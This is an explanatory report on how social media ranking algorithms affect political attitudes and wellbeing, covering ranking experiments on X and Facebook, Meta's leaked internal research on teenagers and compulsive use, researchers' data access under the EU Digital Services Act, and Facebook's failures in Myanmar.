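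Turning the algorithm on moved people's views to the right. They gave more weight to issues that Republicans stress, such as crime and immigration (by 0.11 SD), were more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable (0.08 SD) and took a more pro-Russian view of the war in Ukraine (0.12 SD). On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. Turning the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these measures. Neither change affected affective polarisation or which party people identified with.

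The researchers found a likely reason for the asymmetry in the accounts people followed. X's ranked feed showed more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organisations, and it favoured conservative posts over liberal ones. People newly exposed to it began to follow conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their newest-first feeds. The team checked this among people who had started without the algorithm. The newest-first feeds of those who had switched to ranking contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had not.

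Participants who lost Facebook's ranking kept the friends, Pages and groups they had gathered under it, so turning it off may have removed only part of its influence. If so, that would weaken the case for the most common reading of the 2020 null results. It would also mean that reversing a change to a ranking formula does not undo its effects, which is a problem for a developer that relies on rolling back mistakes.

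The X result also has weaknesses. The effect of turning the algorithm on was estimated from about 1,200 people who had chosen the newest-first feed. They were older and better educated than the other participants. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but people who like to control what they read may also react differently to ranking. Most participants' compliance was self-reported. X is also more political than Facebook, and its owner's preferences may affect its ranking. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that their mechanism explains why deactivation can have political effects when turning off the ranking does not. That fits a 2018 experiment in which leaving Facebook reduced polarisation, but leaving Facebook in 2020 did not reduce it.

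Two further teams used browser extensions, which can rearrange a page on the user's computer before it appears. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2025) describes a ten-day experiment during the 2024 campaign that moved posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people. This changed affective polarisation by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. People who saw fewer such posts also reported about 5 points less anger while scrolling, and people who saw more reported about 5 points more. These effects on mood had faded by the survey after the experiment.

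Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how often people used X, liked posts or shared them. With so few participants, that is weak evidence that the change would not reduce engagement. In the group that saw more hostility, for instance, people reshared 1.07% of posts, against 0.52% in its control group, and the difference still was not statistically significant.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer and larger version. They tested five new ranking algorithms, three chosen through a competition and two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, their extension changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. Some algorithms promoted posts that show compassion or reasoning, and one of those also demoted insults and outrage. Another replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted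 both Republicans and Democrats would value. One added reliable news, and one showed posts that contradicted stereotypes of each party.

Averaged over all five, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD. The gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other shrank by 1.5 points out of 100. That gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of growth. Time spent rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X and fell by 0.37 on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit. The increase on X suggests that the platform's own formula was not ranking posts in the way that keeps people longest, and that a less divisive feed need not lose money. But participants also rated their experiences on the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038 SD, mainly because of the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. Wellbeing, news knowledge and support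 for political violence did not change.

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and make up the sample. Only 3,739 completed the final survey. The team had planned for as many as 12,000. People left the treatment and control groups at similar rates, which protects the comparison between them, but those who stayed for months may be unusually patient with an altered feed. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones.

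These effects are small, but sample size does not fully explain why the 2020 tests missed one like them, because Nyhan and colleagues estimated that they could have detected a change of 0.019 SD in affective polarisation. The results may differ because the researchers changed different things. The like-minded experiment demoted posts based on who wrote them, so it demoted a friend's holiday photographs along with their political posts. Piccardi and colleagues selected posts by their content, as did most of the algorithms in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

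### Designs that could measure the whole system

The independent tests also changed feeds for individual users. Stray and colleagues say the tests probably captured "equilibrium effects" because they ran for six months, by which they mean that each user had time to adjust to a new feed. They say they could not estimate what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed. They expect the effect would be larger, because calmer users would share calmer posts and creators would adapt to the new rewards. This is plausible but has not been tested at scale.

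Simulation is the easiest way to test a newest-first feed for all users. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models such a switch, with people seeing posts from accounts they retweeted the month before. Engagement falls by an average of 1.5 retweets per user, but in about a third of the months it rises. A short real-world trial could therefore find the opposite of the average effect, depending on when it ran. The model tracks retweets, so it can't show how the switch would affect people's beliefs.

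Experiments can also follow an effect from one person to the next. *Social influence and political mobilization* describes one from the 2010 congressional elections, in which researchers randomly varied the voting reminders that 61 million Facebook users saw. They compared people who got the message with people who did not, then compared the two groups' friends. The reminder brought out about 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through their friends, so a study of the recipients alone would have missed more than four-fifths of the extra votes. The same approach would work for a ranking change, although it would detect effects that pass between friends, not how professional creators respond.

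To capture that as well, a platform would have to change the feed for whole communities at once and leave others alone, much as Facebook's campus-by-campus launch did by accident. This takes many more people. Suppose a company assigned 200 cities at random to the old or new ranking and surveyed 1,000 users in each. People in the same city resemble one another, so each extra person adds less information. If 1% of the variation in attitudes lies between cities, the effective sample is

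$$\frac{200 \times 1{,}000}{1 + (1{,}000 - 1) \times 0.01} \approx 18{,}200$$

The 200,000 answers would give about as much statistical precision as 18,200 independent ones, enough to detect an effect of roughly 0.04 SD. A platform could run this test with the tools it uses for ordinary staged releases, but it would have to keep the two groups of cities on different feeds for a year or more to give creators time to change. Politicians and national news outlets would still be posting to both groups, so the test would miss whatever they would do differently once every feed had changed.

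## What the companies' own research had found

Staff at Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, had been studying the effects of its products since at least 2016. Leaks and lawsuits have since made much of their work public, and most of the documents come from Facebook. They show what some employees believed and when, which outsiders previously had to guess.

### Extremist groups and divisive posts

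In 2016 Monica Lee, a sociologist on Facebook's research staff, found extremist content thriving in more than a third of the large German political groups she examined on the platform. Facebook's own recommendation tools, mainly "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover", accounted for 64% of joins to extremist groups. The public learned of this about four years later, when the Wall Street Journal published its investigation *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* in May 2020 (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020).

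Lee had information that the academics studying YouTube lacked, because Facebook could see which suggestion had led someone to join a group. Some of those people might have found the groups anyway, so the tools directly caused at most 64% of the joins, but the finding still concerned a specific feature. Facebook later stopped recommending civic groups for a time, and after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 it cancelled its plans to resume, according to Election Law Blog. This was more than four years after Lee's presentation.

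Facebook looked at the problem more broadly in 2017 and 2018, through a task force called Common Ground and new "Integrity Teams". A 2018 slide for executives read "our algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness". It included a warning that, if left unchecked, Facebook would show people more and more divisive content to hold their attention. The slide became public about two years later. The 2020 election experiments, which found little change in attitudes, don't contradict it, because its claim is about what people see and respond to.

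The teams also proposed fixes. Facebook's metrics gave someone who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 posts far more influence over the ranking than someone who interacted with 15, and these heavy users were much more partisan than average. Carlos Gomez Uribe, who had run Netflix's recommendations before joining Facebook, backed a proposal called "Sparing Sharing" to limit their influence. Joel Kaplan, the policy chief, worried that it would penalise publishers with enthusiastic followers. Horwitz and Seetharaman report that Mark Zuckerberg approved the change but cut its weighting by 80%.

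Kaplan said he was bringing rigour to a process that needed it, and engineers can let their politics influence a ranking formula. But the executives were choosing between engagement, political neutrality and a less divisive site, and nobody outside the company knew about the choice.

### What Instagram asked teenagers

The best-known internal research concerns Instagram. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal began publishing the Facebook Files, a series based on the documents Frances Haugen had taken. *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) described five presentations on teenagers' mental health that researchers had made over 18 months.

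One presentation, shared internally in October 2019, combined focus groups of 40 British and American teenagers with a survey of about 2,600 more. Teenagers in the focus groups blamed Instagram for rising anxiety and depression without being prompted. More than 40% of the surveyed teenagers who had felt unattractive said the feeling began on Instagram. Another 2019 study surveyed 22,410 people in six countries. One of its slides, which made headlines, read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." In March 2020, researchers warned that the Explore page, where an algorithm picks the photos and videos, could lead users deep into harmful content.

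Facebook replied within two weeks. Its head of research made three main objections in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021).

The first was selective quotation. The one-in-three figure covered only girls who already had body image problems, not all girls. Of that group, 22% said Instagram made them feel better about their bodies, and 45.5% said it made no difference. For each of the other 11 problems on the slide, including loneliness, anxiety and sadness, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

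The second objection was that some of the samples were small. Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1* says that fewer than 150 girls across the six countries answered the body-image questions, because the survey gave each person only some of its questions. With 150 respondents, even a perfectly random sample would leave a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points either side of the one-in-three figure. The plausible range for the gap between the 32.5% who felt worse and the 22% who felt better would run from about −1 to 22 points, so the study can't establish that Instagram hurt more of these girls than it helped.

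Raychoudhury's third objection was that the research was meant to improve the product, so staff deliberately highlighted the worst results, because those needed fixing, and wrote for colleagues who knew the limits of the data. Facebook released notes on the October 2019 presentation in which it said the research method was unsuitable for testing claims about cause.

Facebook was right about the headline, and some outsiders agreed. Digital Wellbeing published the slides and concluded that they were no "smoking gun". Candice Odgers told Michigan Public (2021) that the wider literature was "mostly null". But Facebook's argument that teenagers' opinions can't show harm from Instagram also undermines its own reassurance. The favourable results on the 11 other problems rest on the same kind of opinion, so they don't demonstrate a benefit.

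Facebook also had much larger surveys. A brief for US school districts suing the social media companies, published by the law firm Lieff Cabraser (2025), cites a survey of more than 50,000 Instagram users in which 48% of teenage girls said they often or always compared their appearance with other people's. In a survey of 100,000 people, about one in ten said they often or always compared themselves unfavourably with others on Instagram. These surveys don't establish cause either, but they show that the concern did not rest on 150 girls alone.

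The survey data on suicidal thoughts can support opposite impressions. The Journal reported that among teenagers who said they had such thoughts, 6% of Americans and 13% of Britons traced them to Instagram. Raychoudhury answered that this was only about 1% of everyone surveyed, or roughly 26 people. But about 22 million American teenagers used Instagram each day, and if the true share among them were half of 1%, that would be 110,000 teenagers. However, 26 answers are too few for a reliable national figure, and the teenagers could be wrong about the cause.

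Executives said little about this while the research was under way. In January 2020 Instagram staff briefed Jonathan Haidt on their efforts against bullying, and he later said nobody suggested they had internal research showing a problem. Zuckerberg told Congress in March 2021 that research he had seen suggested social apps could benefit mental health. In August two senators asked for the internal studies, and Facebook replied with a six-page letter that did not include them.

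After the leak, Facebook published two of the presentations with its own notes attached. Some of the researchers were furious. The school districts' brief quotes one who accused the company of "throwing us under the bus and making us sound incompetent". Another asked why it was so hard to take responsibility internally for experiences the company could do more to prevent.

### Project Mercury

The Instagram surveys asked people what they thought the app did to them, but in late 2019 Facebook designed a study that could test its effects. In the study, code-named Project Mercury, researchers working with the survey firm Nielsen planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month and compare them with people who kept using them. They would combine surveys with usage records from the apps and from participants' phones. An internal document described the design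 as "of much higher quality" than the outside research.

According to slides from September 2020, people in a pilot study who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others. Facebook then stopped the project. The public learned of it in November 2025, when the school districts' lawyers filed their brief in a federal court in California. Insurance Journal reported the news in *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), whose headline follows the plaintiffs' account.

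Meta says the pilot failed. LegalReader's *Lawsuit* (2025) quotes its spokesman Andy Stone as saying that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they quit, and that this does not show the platform's real effect. He said the researchers had designed the study to overcome such expectations and ended it when the pilot showed they had not succeeded. In 2020, staff had similarly blamed negative media coverage for the result. Some colleagues doubted this at the time. Nick Clegg asked whether it was "really possible to claim that the effect is all due to media conditioning/perception". Another employee wondered whether unpublished bad results would make Facebook look like a tobacco company if they leaked.

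Stone's objection has some merit, but it applies equally to the deactivation experiments that Hunt Allcott and his colleagues published, including the one they ran with Meta later in 2020. Meta could have compared participants who expected to feel better with those who did not, and released the results. The brief's account of the pilot omits the number of participants and the size of the effect, so readers cannot tell whether the result was stronger than the small gains in the deactivation experiments.

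Mercury also added less to public knowledge than the phrase "buried evidence" suggests. Allcott's first experiment had already reported a similar result, and Stone said the pilot confirmed public research. Mercury matters more because of what the company told others. In December 2020 the Senate asked whether Facebook could determine if greater use by teenage girls had any correlation with signs of depression, and the company answered "No". The brief calls this a lie. The answer can be defended narrowly, since the question concerned teenage girls and the brief does not say that the pilot included any. But the answer did not disclose that Facebook had recently found lower depression among people who quit, or that it had surveyed teenage girls about Instagram and sadness.

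### Compulsive use

The lawsuits also revealed a series of studies on what Meta's staff called "problematic use". In 2017 a data science intern surveyed 1,300 Facebook users, built a model from their answers and estimated that the company could describe nearly 200,000 people as addicted. He asked to meet Adam Mosseri, then in charge of the News Feed, but Mosseri did not accept.

Later studies were far larger. Meta counted people as having problematic use if, very often or all the time, they felt guilty about Facebook or unable to control their use, and it also harmed their sleep, work, parenting or relationships. In 2018 its staff surveyed 20,000 American users and matched the answers to a month of behavioural data. They rated 3.1% of users as severe cases and 55% as mild ones. Meta published the 3.1% as an upper bound. A 2019 survey of 42,000 people put problematic use at 12.5%, but it covered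 several countries and used revised questions, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. According to Lieff Cabraser's brief, Meta never disclosed the 12.5% figure.

In 2023 Meta began a study, known as MYST, that followed 4,000 American teenagers through a school year. In early results, 28% had difficulty controlling their use of Instagram and 37% paid little attention to how they used it. Parents' supervision made no measurable difference to either. This matters because Stone cites parental controls as one of the protections in Meta's defence, although better tools might work where ordinary supervision does not.

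The brief quotes less from other companies. A TikTok document says that compulsive use "correlates with a slew of negative mental effects" and is "rampant" on the platform. TikTok disputes the accuracy and characterisation of the comments attributed to it. TechSpot reports that Snapchat acknowledged in emails that Snapstreaks, which count the consecutive days two friends have exchanged messages, encouraged compulsive behaviour in teenagers. A YouTube document sets a goal of more "habitual users", which shows a commercial aim but not knowledge of harm.

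### How long the findings stayed inside

| Finding | Method and sample | Found | Public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations led to 64% of extremist group joins | Review of large German political groups | 2016 | May 2020 | About 4 years |
| Algorithms exploit attraction to divisiveness | Internal presentation | 2018 | May 2020 | About 2 years |
| Teenagers blame Instagram for anxiety | Focus groups of 40 | October 2019 | September 2021 | 1.9 years |
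| Instagram worsens body image for a third of affected girls | Under 150 girls in a survey of 22,410 people | 2019 | September 2021 | About 2 years |
| People feel better after a week off Facebook | Pilot of a randomised experiment | September 2020 | November 2025 | 5.2 years |
| 28% of teenagers have trouble controlling Instagram use | Survey of 4,000 over a school year | 2023 | November 2025 | About 2 years |

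These documents are not a fair sample of Meta's research. After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence* announces a catalogue of 31 internal studies that whistleblowers leaked or lawsuits exposed, and both routes favour documents that embarrass the company. Stone calls the lawyers' quotations cherry-picked. Some of the leaked results were reassuring or null, such as a test in which hiding like counts did not improve wellbeing. Meta could address this by publishing the rest of its research, which would also let outsiders see how many studies found nothing.

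The record on extremist groups supports the slow-correction reading's claim that the delay came after detection. Facebook's researcher found the problem and identified the features responsible, but the company took years to drop those recommendations for good. On teenagers, the company had warning signs by 2019 but no sound evidence of cause. Planning documents for the Mercury experiment described it as "one of our first causal approaches" to Facebook's effect on people's lives. Facebook designed the experiment about 13 years after opening to the public in 2006, and nobody outside the company heard of it for another six. The company was not far ahead of academics on cause, but it knew more than they did about what teenagers were telling it and did not share it.

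The company may also have avoided learning more. Sattizahn (2025), a former Meta researcher, told the Senate in written answers that lawyers reviewed all research on sensitive subjects, such as harm to children, at every stage. He said they often told him that entire studies could not go ahead because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the data. This is one former employee's account, but the brief says that MYST began only after senior leaders had resolved a legal dispute over it. By 2023 the earlier studies had led to Senate hearings, which gave the lawyers a reason to object to new ones.

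## Whether outside researchers could get the data

If a company's lawyers can stop its own studies, as Sattizahn described at Meta, the public has to rely on outside researchers to find harms. For most of the time since 2010, those researchers worked with whatever data the platforms chose to release. The European Union gave them a legal route to internal records only in October 2025, about fifteen years after Facebook introduced EdgeRank.

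### Why public posts are not enough

Suppose a platform's new ranking formula sends more posts about extreme dieting to girls who linger on them. In this invented example, 1 in every 100 posts in each girl's feed was about extreme dieting before the change. Afterwards, it is 10 in 100 for 2% of the girls and still 1 in 100 for the rest, so the average rises from 1 to 1.18 in 100.

A researcher who collected only public posts would find about as many dieting posts as before. View counts would show an 18% rise, but that might be a passing fashion, and the researcher could not tell that the same few girls had received all the extra posts. Seeing that requires exposure logs, which record what each user saw and when. A dated history of ranking changes would let the researcher connect the rise to the new formula. The company probably tried the formula on a random set of users first, so its A/B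 test records would also provide a control group.

These records also let researchers run much smaller studies. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of $d$ standard deviations, a study needs about $16/d^2$ people in each group. Suppose the posts worsen the affected girls' mood by 0.5 SD. If researchers can run both formulas on every girl's data, they can identify the girls in each group whom the change would affect, and they need only 64 of them per group. Without the records, they have to compare all the girls, only 2% of whom are affected, so the average effect falls to 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 SD. Detecting that takes 160,000 girls in each group.

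*Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026) argues that platform data can show what a system did but not how it affected people. Someone also has to ask girls how they feel. Meta could combine platform data with people's own reports, as it did in its studies of problematic use.

### Access at the platforms' discretion

In April 2018, weeks after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook agreed to share data through Social Science One, a body led by Harvard political scientist Gary King and Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily. The main dataset, released in February 2020, covered about 38 million links, and Facebook had added random noise to the counts to protect privacy.

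In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, noticed that figures in a dataset Facebook had given researchers did not match the company's new report on its most viewed posts. Facebook admitted that the dataset left out about half of its US users, those whose political leaning its software could not infer. Anyone who had used the data to estimate what a typical American saw would probably have overstated how much of it was political. The dataset also included only links that users had publicly shared at least 100 times. Budak and colleagues found that this threshold makes fake news sites look more widely read than they are.

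Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University tried to collect data without relying on Facebook to supply it. Thousands of volunteers for their project, the Ad Observatory, installed a browser extension that copied the political advertisements Facebook showed them. Facebook demanded in October 2020 that the researchers stop, and in August 2021 it disabled their accounts, citing privacy and its 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. An FTC official replied that the settlement did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and found that it did not collect users' personal posts or information about their friends.

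Researchers then lost other sources of data. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) recounts that Twitter, by then owned by Elon Musk, ended free access for academics in 2023 and that Meta shut down CrowdTangle the following year. Journalists and academics had used CrowdTangle to see which public posts on Facebook and Instagram drew the most reactions. Facebook executives had complained, fairly, that reactions are a poor guide to what people see. The Meta Content Library, which replaced CrowdTangle in August 2024, includes view counts, but it excluded most newsrooms when it opened.

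None of these three tools recorded who saw a post, so losing two of them harmed research on what people publish and share more than research on harms like the one in the example. Gardener (2026), in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*, reports that a British taskforce still found significant barriers to data access this September. Amy Orben, whose history of technology panics supports the sceptics, co-chaired the taskforce.

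### Two routes under Article 40

The EU's Digital Services Act made this voluntary access mandatory for platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 covers research on "systemic risks", a broad category that includes threats to elections, fundamental rights and the protection of minors.

Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on the platform, and has applied since 2023. Researchers apply to the platform, which decides on the application itself and must give access "without undue delay". According to Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, show that they need it, and use it only to study systemic risks. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, matters most here because many of the platforms have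 their European base in Ireland.

Article 40(4) covers internal data. Ohme and Seiling (2026), in *Finally, Access*, list exposure logs and moderation records among the material that researchers can request. The Commission's detailed rules, known as the delegated act, took effect on 29 October 2025 and made the procedure usable:

1. The researcher files an application through an EU portal, either with the regulator at home or with the regulator in the country where the platform is established. The home regulator gives only a preliminary opinion.
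2. The regulator in the platform's country has 80 working days to decide. It checks seven conditions, which Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* sets out. They add to the public-data conditions an affiliation with a research organisation and a commitment to publish the results free of charge.
3. If the application passes, the regulator sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data.
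4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on one of two grounds. It can say that it does not have the data, or that releasing it would create serious weaknesses in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the regulator has 15 days to respond.
5. The two sides may go to mediation, and the platform can appeal to a court. Once the researcher has access, the regulator keeps monitoring the project and can withdraw permission, according to Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, a law firm's guide.

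Researchers also have to know what data to ask for. Platforms must publish catalogues of their internal data, but the ones they have produced are thin. Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS* reports that Victor Alamercery, a European Commission official, told a meeting in Paris that researchers had never before had access to individual exposure data or the results of algorithm tests. This is broadly right, although Meta let the academics in its 2020 election project work with such data on its own terms. Alamercery also conceded that the platforms still produce the data themselves, so researchers need to check it against other sources, which is how Giglietto caught the Social Science One error.

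### Requests, refusals and a fine

Demand looked strong before the vetted route opened. In the Irish regulator's survey of 116 researchers, 103 planned to apply within a year, for a total of 602 requests, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators across the EU had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. By mid-September, more than ten months after the portal opened, regulators had approved none, according to notes on a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026).

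Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe one refusal in *If at first you don't succeed*. On 28 October 2025, their team applied through the Dutch regulator for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026 because it found that they failed five of the seven conditions. It found that they had not proved they were researchers, although they worked full time at two universities, because their documents were in neither English nor Irish. They had applied before the regulator published its guidance.

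They accept much of the blame for the delay. They write that an Article 40 request, unlike a grant application, is a legal act that someone can challenge in an Irish court, not a conversation among colleagues, so universities should involve their lawyers and security staff from the start. The low number of applications may partly reflect that burden. A regulator that sends out a flawed request also risks losing the first court case, which would slow every later applicant. No platform had yet received a request, so the delay is weak evidence that platforms are blocking the vetted route.

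Obstruction is easier to show with public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the Act, attributing €40 million of the fine to researchers' access. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) examines the Commission's reasoning, which a US congressional committee had published. It reports that X had no defined process for assessing applications in the first five months and granted none. In May 2024 X accepted 4.7% of applications. X told the Commission that three employees handled the requests part-time. They often asked for more information on one point and then rejected the application on another.

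The data access X offered researchers matched a package that anyone could buy for $5,000 a month. The Commission concluded that platforms may not charge researchers fees that restrict their access, or reject them only because they lack an affiliation or live outside the EU.

Researchers have also won in court. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin non-profit, sued X for public data ahead of the Hungarian elections. It had lost an earlier case over German elections because it waited too long to sue. This time a lower court held that it lacked jurisdiction, but on 17 February 2026 Berlin's higher regional court ordered X to give access without quotas until 30 June. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, write from the winning side that the ruling lets researchers enforce Article 40(12) themselves in their home courts, instead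 of paying for a case in Ireland. The ruling does not strictly bind other German courts.

In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to provide free access, speed up its vetting and stop forbidding eligible researchers to collect public posts with software. X has six months to carry out the plan, and an outside auditor will check the result. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, suspects that X may only be trying to avoid daily penalties. X's legal challenge to the decision is still pending.

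Platforms differ greatly in how often they approve researchers' requests for data. *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms* (Bruns, 2026) describes tracking by the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, which found that X rejected about three-quarters of the applications researchers reported, while TikTok approved about three-quarters. Approval doesn't guarantee complete data. Stravato Emes cites analyses in which the official research tools omitted about half of what Instagram's Explore page showed users and a quarter of the videos in TikTok's For You feed.

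Both the fine and the Berlin ruling concern public posts, so neither would help a researcher find the girls in the dieting example. Researchers can get the internal data that could reveal them only through the route that nobody had yet used successfully.

### Collecting data from the user's side

Researchers can also get data through donation, in which users request their own records from a platform under EU privacy law and pass them on. This can show what each person was exposed to without the platform having to approve the project. But platforms decide what goes in the files. Stravato Emes reports that TikTok's files contain only time-stamped links, not the videos, so once a link expires nobody can tell what the person watched.

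Browser extensions can record the content itself, as the Ad Observatory's did, and even reorder a feed, as in the experiments on X. They mostly miss what people see in phone apps. They also depend on volunteers, which is a serious problem when few people are affected. In Chen and colleagues' YouTube study, about seven participants did most of the extremist viewing. A project on the invented dieting posts would need about 3,200 volunteers to include 64 affected girls, and the most vulnerable might be the least likely to sign up.

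Automated test accounts need no volunteers and put nobody's privacy at risk. Audits that use them can produce useful evidence about the recommender, for example by showing that a new account which lingers on dieting videos soon receives more of them, but they can't show how many real girls behave that way or how they feel afterwards. Small choices about the accounts, such as how long each session lasts, can also change the conclusion. And a platform may alter its system during the audit without telling the auditors.

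Researchers can use a browser extension to randomise the changes they make to users' feeds, but they can't use it to recover what the platform did in earlier years. Those who start collecting data after concerns are raised have no earlier data to compare with, and have to ask the company for its old logs.

### Privacy and trade secrets

The platforms' main objection is that researchers cannot be trusted with sensitive data. The objection has some merit. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at the University of Cambridge, built a Facebook app that about 270,000 people installed, used it to collect data on as many as 87 million people, and passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Removing names is not enough protection either. In 2006 AOL released the search histories of about 650,000 users with names replaced by numbers, and reporters soon identified one user from her searches.

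The objection is weak for public posts. Weller pointed out that the platforms regularly sell this data, and paying for data doesn't make a buyer more careful with it than a university would be. X also argued that it had to reject applicants outside the EU to protect personal data. The Commission answered that X is responsible for complying with EU privacy law when it transfers data abroad.

Exposure logs are more sensitive, because a record of what a teenager lingered on may reveal an eating disorder. Article 40 addresses this through vetting, security standards and limits on what data each project receives. But Goanta and Iamnitchi warn that if researchers can't share such data, their peers can't reproduce the results, and Alamercery acknowledged a tension between keeping data secure and making it usable.

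Privacy is a poor reason to withhold the other records that would help most. The weights in a ranking formula, the dates when they changed and the average result of each A/B test describe the system, and they identify no user if the groups are large. According to Weller, researchers have asked for the A/B test data. To refuse, a platform would have to cite trade secrets or security, for instance by arguing that spammers could use the details to manipulate the ranking. X has weakened the trade secret argument by publishing its own weights. A platform could address the security concern by sharing only old formulas and test results, which would be enough to study past harm.

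## Facebook in Myanmar and unequal monitoring across countries

The EU's data rules cover risks inside the European Union. Myanmar had no such law, and for years Facebook employed almost nobody who could read what its users there wrote. In 2017 Myanmar's security forces killed thousands of Rohingya, a mainly Muslim minority, and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. For years before that, Facebook posts had described the Rohingya as invaders and animals.

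### Fast growth and early warnings

Myanmar's military rulers censored all publications until 2011, when a nominally civilian government began to open up the telephone market. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) reports that mobile penetration rose from 2% in 2011 to 93% in 2017, and internet penetration from 0.23% to 26%. Phones usually came with the Facebook app installed, and shopkeepers often set up profiles for their customers. In July 2016 Facebook and the state telecoms agency launched a text-only version that used no paid data. Facebook had about 10 million users in Myanmar that year and 20 million, two-fifths of the population, by 2018. For many of them it was the main source of news.

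People began warning Facebook about hate speech in Myanmar before most of its users there had joined. In November 2013 Aela Callan, an Australian journalist, raised the problem with Elliot Schrage, a Facebook vice-president. She told Reuters that he did not put her in touch with anyone who could deal with it. Between March and December 2014 Matt Schissler, a doctoral student, told Facebook officials that people were using fake accounts to spread rumours and hatred, and he and other activists sent examples. In July 2014 a viral post falsely blamed two Muslim men for a rape in Mandalay. Deadly riots followed, and the authorities temporarily blocked Facebook. In 2015 David Madden, a technology entrepreneur in Myanmar, told staff at Facebook's headquarters that the platform could play the role that radio had played in the Rwandan genocide.

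Facebook had very few people to act on such reports. Stecklow (2018), in *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar*, found that in 2014 the company had one reviewer who spoke Burmese, a contractor in Dublin. A second started in early 2015. Contractors in Manila also reviewed content from Myanmar, but in English, and one recalled telling Facebook that they did not know Burmese. Facebook did not offer its menus in Burmese until 2015.

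Software could not make up for the lack of monitoring, partly because of a problem with fonts. Computers store each character as a number, and the international Unicode standard assigns those numbers. Most phones in Myanmar used Zawgyi, a font that gives some of the same numbers to different characters and allows several ways of storing the same word. A program trained on Unicode text therefore misreads Zawgyi, and a filter that looks for a slur misses it when it is stored as a different sequence. In 2018 Facebook's translation tool translated a Burmese call to kill every Muslim in the country as an English sentence about a rainbow.

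On 25 August 2017 the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, an armed group, attacked at least 30 security posts. The security forces responded with massacres, rape and arson across northern Rakhine State, in western Myanmar. In September chain messages on Facebook's Messenger warned Buddhists of an imminent Muslim attack, while similar messages warned Muslims about Buddhists. Mark Zuckerberg later cited this as a case where Facebook's systems had detected the problem. Six Myanmar organisations replied in an open letter that they, not Facebook's systems, had found the messages, and that they had emailed the company after the messages had already spread for days.

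### What Facebook admitted in 2018

The UN Human Rights Council set up a fact-finding mission on Myanmar in March 2017. In 2018 the mission found that social media had played a "significant" role and that Facebook's response had been "slow and ineffective". Its investigators had repeatedly reported to Facebook a post that called a human rights defender a traitor for allegedly cooperating with the mission. People had shared the post more than 1,000 times, and some comments called for the man's death. The mission also regretted that Facebook could not provide hate speech figures for Myanmar alone, so nobody could judge whether its response was adequate.

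When the mission published its main findings in August 2018, Facebook banned Senior General Min Aung Hlaing, the head of the armed forces, removed pages and accounts with almost 12 million followers, and conceded that it had been too slow to act. In November it published the *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which it had paid BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights, to produce. BSR kept editorial control. In *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) acknowledged on the company's behalf that before 2018 "we weren't doing enough" to prevent people from using the platform to incite violence.

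BSR's *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar* (2018) attributes incitement on Facebook to "a minority of users" in a country with low digital literacy and a weak rule of law. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) objected that news outlets had treated the assessment as a confession when its findings gave a different picture.

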